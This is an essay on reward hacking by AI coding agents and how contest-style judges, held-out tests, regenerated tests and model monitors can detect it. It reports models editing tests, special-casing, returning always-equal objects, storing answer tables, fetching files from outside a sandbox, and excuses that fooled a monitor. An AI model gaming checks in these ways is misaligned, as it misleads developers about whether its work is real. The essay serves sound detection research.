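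The compiler can also leak files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which an outside tester ran the model in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model's code fetched files from outside the sandbox during compilation. The contestant who attacked the IOI's grader in 2015 also began with a compile-time trick.

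The same document gives rates from actual training. Anthropic searched training episodes for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In the environments its recent models shared, it flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Few attempts earned a reward. In a large family of coding environments, about 0.06% of the new model's episodes contained cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. These figures cover answers taken from elsewhere, so they don't measure how often a model wrote special cases for tests it was allowed to see.

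In a forum post, Taucher (2025) quotes an Anthropic system card (2025) that distinguishes hard-coding (printing the expected values directly) from special-casing (writing a solution that isn't general enough). According to Gabor and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests on 5% of a set of tasks that Anthropic had chosen because they invite cheating, and an automatic classifier flagged 14%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%.

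### What a contest judge prevents

Zhong and colleagues found that models passed impossible tests in four ways. Some models edited the tests, and some wrote special cases for them. Others returned an object that compares equal to anything, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call.

A contest judge rules out all of these except the special cases. The program can't reach the test files. The judge starts a new process for each test, so a counter restarts at zero. A separate checker examines the text the program prints, so a deceptive object is useless. The exit-code trick also fails because a program that stops early without printing the right output is marked wrong.

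Nobody in these studies ran the same agents under a full contest judge, so this argument is based on how the judge works, not on measurements. It applies best to contest problems, because tests for software repairs usually call functions inside the agent's code, which makes it harder to keep the tests and the code separate. The code can also recognise more than its input. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists programs that behave differently when they detect a particular file path, expected string or piece of test equipment.

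### Written rules and appeals

The IOI also forbids contestants to fit a program to extracted tests. A written rule like this can work well on a model. Zhong and colleagues compared different instructions for the contest problems with contradictory tests. All the instructions forbade editing the tests, but the strictest also told the model to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the problem statement. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose version to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%.

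An instruction alone is weaker in training than in a contest, because the model learns to break the rule if the grader rewards programs that break it. The IOI can disqualify a contestant who cheats. A training grader would similarly have to detect the violation and withhold the reward.

Contestants who think a task is faulty can ask the committee, and their delegation leaders can appeal. Zhong and colleagues gave models a similar option, a phrase they could use to end the attempt and call for a person. On software tasks with contradictory tests, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing extra submissions raised the models' average rate of honest passes from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

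These experiments tested finished models. To use appeals in training, a developer would have to reward justified appeals and should probably penalise unjustified ones, as Codeforces does with failed hacks. Otherwise the model could earn rewards by appealing every hard problem.

### Held-out tests or a model that reads the code

Gabor and colleagues compared two ways of catching programs with stored answers. One is to treat a program as suspicious if it passes the visible tests but fails a held-out test. Across the three agents, this identified 7 of the 13 programs with stored answers. Of the other six, three passed every test, all on faulty problems, and three failed even the visible tests.

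Held-out tests also flagged four honest programs, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every held-out test although they didn't solve the problem in general. The held-out tests came from the same set as the visible ones and had the same weaknesses.

The alternative was to have GPT-5 read the problem statement and the finished program. On the 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code, it missed 2 of the 12 confirmed cases and wrongly flagged 3 other programs. Both misses were on a problem with an incorrect test, which GPT-5 couldn't have detected because it wasn't shown the tests. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add very little to this kind of review. But people examined only 27 programs, mostly ones that a test or model had flagged, so cheating that every method missed wouldn't appear in these figures.

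Using models to detect cheating by reading an agent's work is less effective on larger programs. In Zhong and colleagues' study, models that read the full record of that work caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. In one missed case, the agent had justified the wrong behaviour as compatibility with older versions, and the monitoring model accepted that justification. If developers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a model in training might learn to write such excuses. Excuses don't change the results of held-out tests, which is a good reason to keep those tests even if they catch less cheating.

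### The gap on regenerated tests

Developers of training graders can turn the IOI's check with a new random seed into a measurement:

gap = pass rate on the graded tests − pass rate on regenerated tests

The toy prime problem asked for the number of primes up to n, with n between 1 and 10, and its graded tests were n = 1, 4 and 10. Suppose the generator picks new values of n from that range, with each value equally likely.

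| Program | Length | Pass rate, graded tests | Average pass rate, new tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | 130 bytes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer table for all ten inputs | 76 bytes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Test-specific code | 74 bytes | 100% | 40% | 60 points |

The test-specific code also contained the answer for the sample, n = 5, so it is right for four of the ten possible inputs. If n could be as large as 1,000, the code would be right for four inputs in a thousand, and the gap would grow to 99.6 points. A complete answer table would need a thousand numbers, or less than 5 kB, and would still have no gap. Legitimate tables therefore need no special exception under this measure.

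A program with a gap of zero can still be incorrect. Claude Code's three successful heuristics would probably have little or no gap, like the false strategy in the IOI's heap game.

A gap also doesn't prove that a model has learned the tests. A heuristic that passed 30 tests by luck might pass only 27 of 30 new ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Developers can avoid this error by averaging the gap over all of a model's attempts instead of only the rewarded ones, because programs written without knowledge of the tests do equally well on both sets on average. If the average gap grows during training, the model is probably learning the tests.

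This takes many problems. If a program solves 90% of tests and is run on 30 old and 30 new ones, chance alone typically moves the gap between its two pass rates by about 8 percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 problems reduces that to about a quarter of a point.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, while the held-out tests combined those features. One agent, asked to build a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

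Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software ranked programs by their visible score, so it selected the table instead. Zhao and colleagues didn't train any models, but a training grader that rewards the visible score would also reward the table more than the compiler.

SpecBench's gap between visible and held-out scores measures more than stored answers. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its features worked alone but not together, not because the agent had memorised anything. Regenerated tests of the same single features would probably have shown almost no gap. The IOI's version therefore isolates fitting to particular tests, while SpecBench's also detects incomplete software.

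Developers could go further and generate new tests for every attempt. Each program would then be written before its tests, so the smaller figure of 299 random tests would apply however many attempts the model had made. Some wrong programs would still pass by luck, but the same program would usually fail on its next attempt. Zhang cites a finding that random errors of this kind do little harm to training at rates up to 15%. The grader would have to run a trusted solution on every new input, which takes time. None of these studies compares fixed and fresh tests in training, so the benefit is still inferred from contests.

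### Would a length limit help?

A length limit would catch test-specific code only if the stored answers took up more space than a general solution. In the toy problem, the program with stored answers is 74 bytes and the general solution is 130, so any limit that rejected the first would also reject the second.

A limit on source length also works poorly for real training problems with short outputs. With ten tests, a program can store ten nine-digit answers, each with a short hash to recognise its input, in about 230 bytes. Few genuine solutions to hard problems are that short, so a limit strict enough to block the table would reject most of them too. A limit would work better for long outputs, since ten lists of 200,000 six-digit numbers come to about 14 MB, far above any contest's source limit.

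A limit on program length could do harm for larger software. On the C compiler task, a limit of 5,000 lines would have allowed the 2,900-line answer table and rejected the genuine 7,900-line compiler. A reward for shorter programs would also have favoured the table. The reference solutions in SpecBench average 19,500 lines, so a limit that allowed them would leave plenty of room for stored answers.

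The counting bound doesn't justify a length limit in training, because with a 64 KB limit it guarantees little without about 36 million random tests. None of these studies describes a training grader with a length limit. The argument for one is an analogy with contests, and the compiler example is evidence against it.

### One object or a reusable program

Some tasks need only an answer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps those that an automatic evaluator scores highly. It found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. A checker can confirm the arrangement from its coordinates by computing the 175,528 distances between pairs of sphere centers. The result would be just as good if the program that found it failed in 12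 dimensions or contained only the coordinates.

This is an output-only task that meets the same conditions as Double Crypt at the IOI, so any method is fair. A gap on regenerated tests would be meaningless because there is only one input.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The method works on any such matrices, but a checker can verify it without test inputs by expanding the formulas algebraically and confirming that they always give the right product.

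Most reusable programs don't allow such a complete check. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had to work on future jobs that nobody could list in advance, so a high score on recorded jobs wasn't enough. Google measured the rule in live operation and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

In both kinds of task, a system that searches for high scores will also find errors in the checker. Gabor and colleagues recall that GenProg, an early program-repair system, had to sort a list and returned an empty one, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. Zhong and colleagues mention a simulated aircraft landing from 1998, in which an evolved program used a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero. Both checkers had the same kind of fault as a Triple Peaks checker that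 did not limit the number of peaks.

Whether an answer is enough also depends on why the developer wants it. A developer who wants a new arrangement of spheres can accept one however the model found it. But when the aim is to train a model to search for constructions, a remembered solution earns the same reward as one found by searching and teaches the model little. Solutions to Triple Peaks are public, for example, so a model may remember one. A developer could ask for 23 peaks instead of 20 and set a new target.
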